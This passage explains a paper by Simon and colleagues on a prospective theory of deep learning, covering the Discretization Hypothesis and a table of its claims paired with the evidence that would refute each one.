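The paper's title gives no deadline, so not finding a theory by any given year could not refute it. But Simon and colleagues expect a theory to settle ten open problems in the next decade, and some of their claims could be proved wrong sooner. One is the Discretization Hypothesis, which treats a real network as an approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Under this hypothesis, a larger network is like a finer grid, and keeping the network finite saves computation but typically makes the results worse.

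| Claim or hope | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Theorists can calculate scaling exponents before training | The calculations keep missing the measured exponents, or succeed only on small models |
| Finite networks approximate infinite ones | Finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide |
| Networks trained in different ways learn similar representations | The similarity disappears under other reasonable measures |
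| Networks prefer functions that are simple in some precise sense | Every proposed measure of simplicity fits only special cases |
| Theory will greatly reduce tuning | Engineers still have to search for new settings whenever they change the design |

Simon and colleagues themselves state what would refute the Discretization Hypothesis, though they admit nobody has yet made it precise. Several of the other entries are questions they leave open, and a clear negative answer would also be progress. Scaling exponents are the cleanest test because theorists can publish a predicted value before anyone trains the models.
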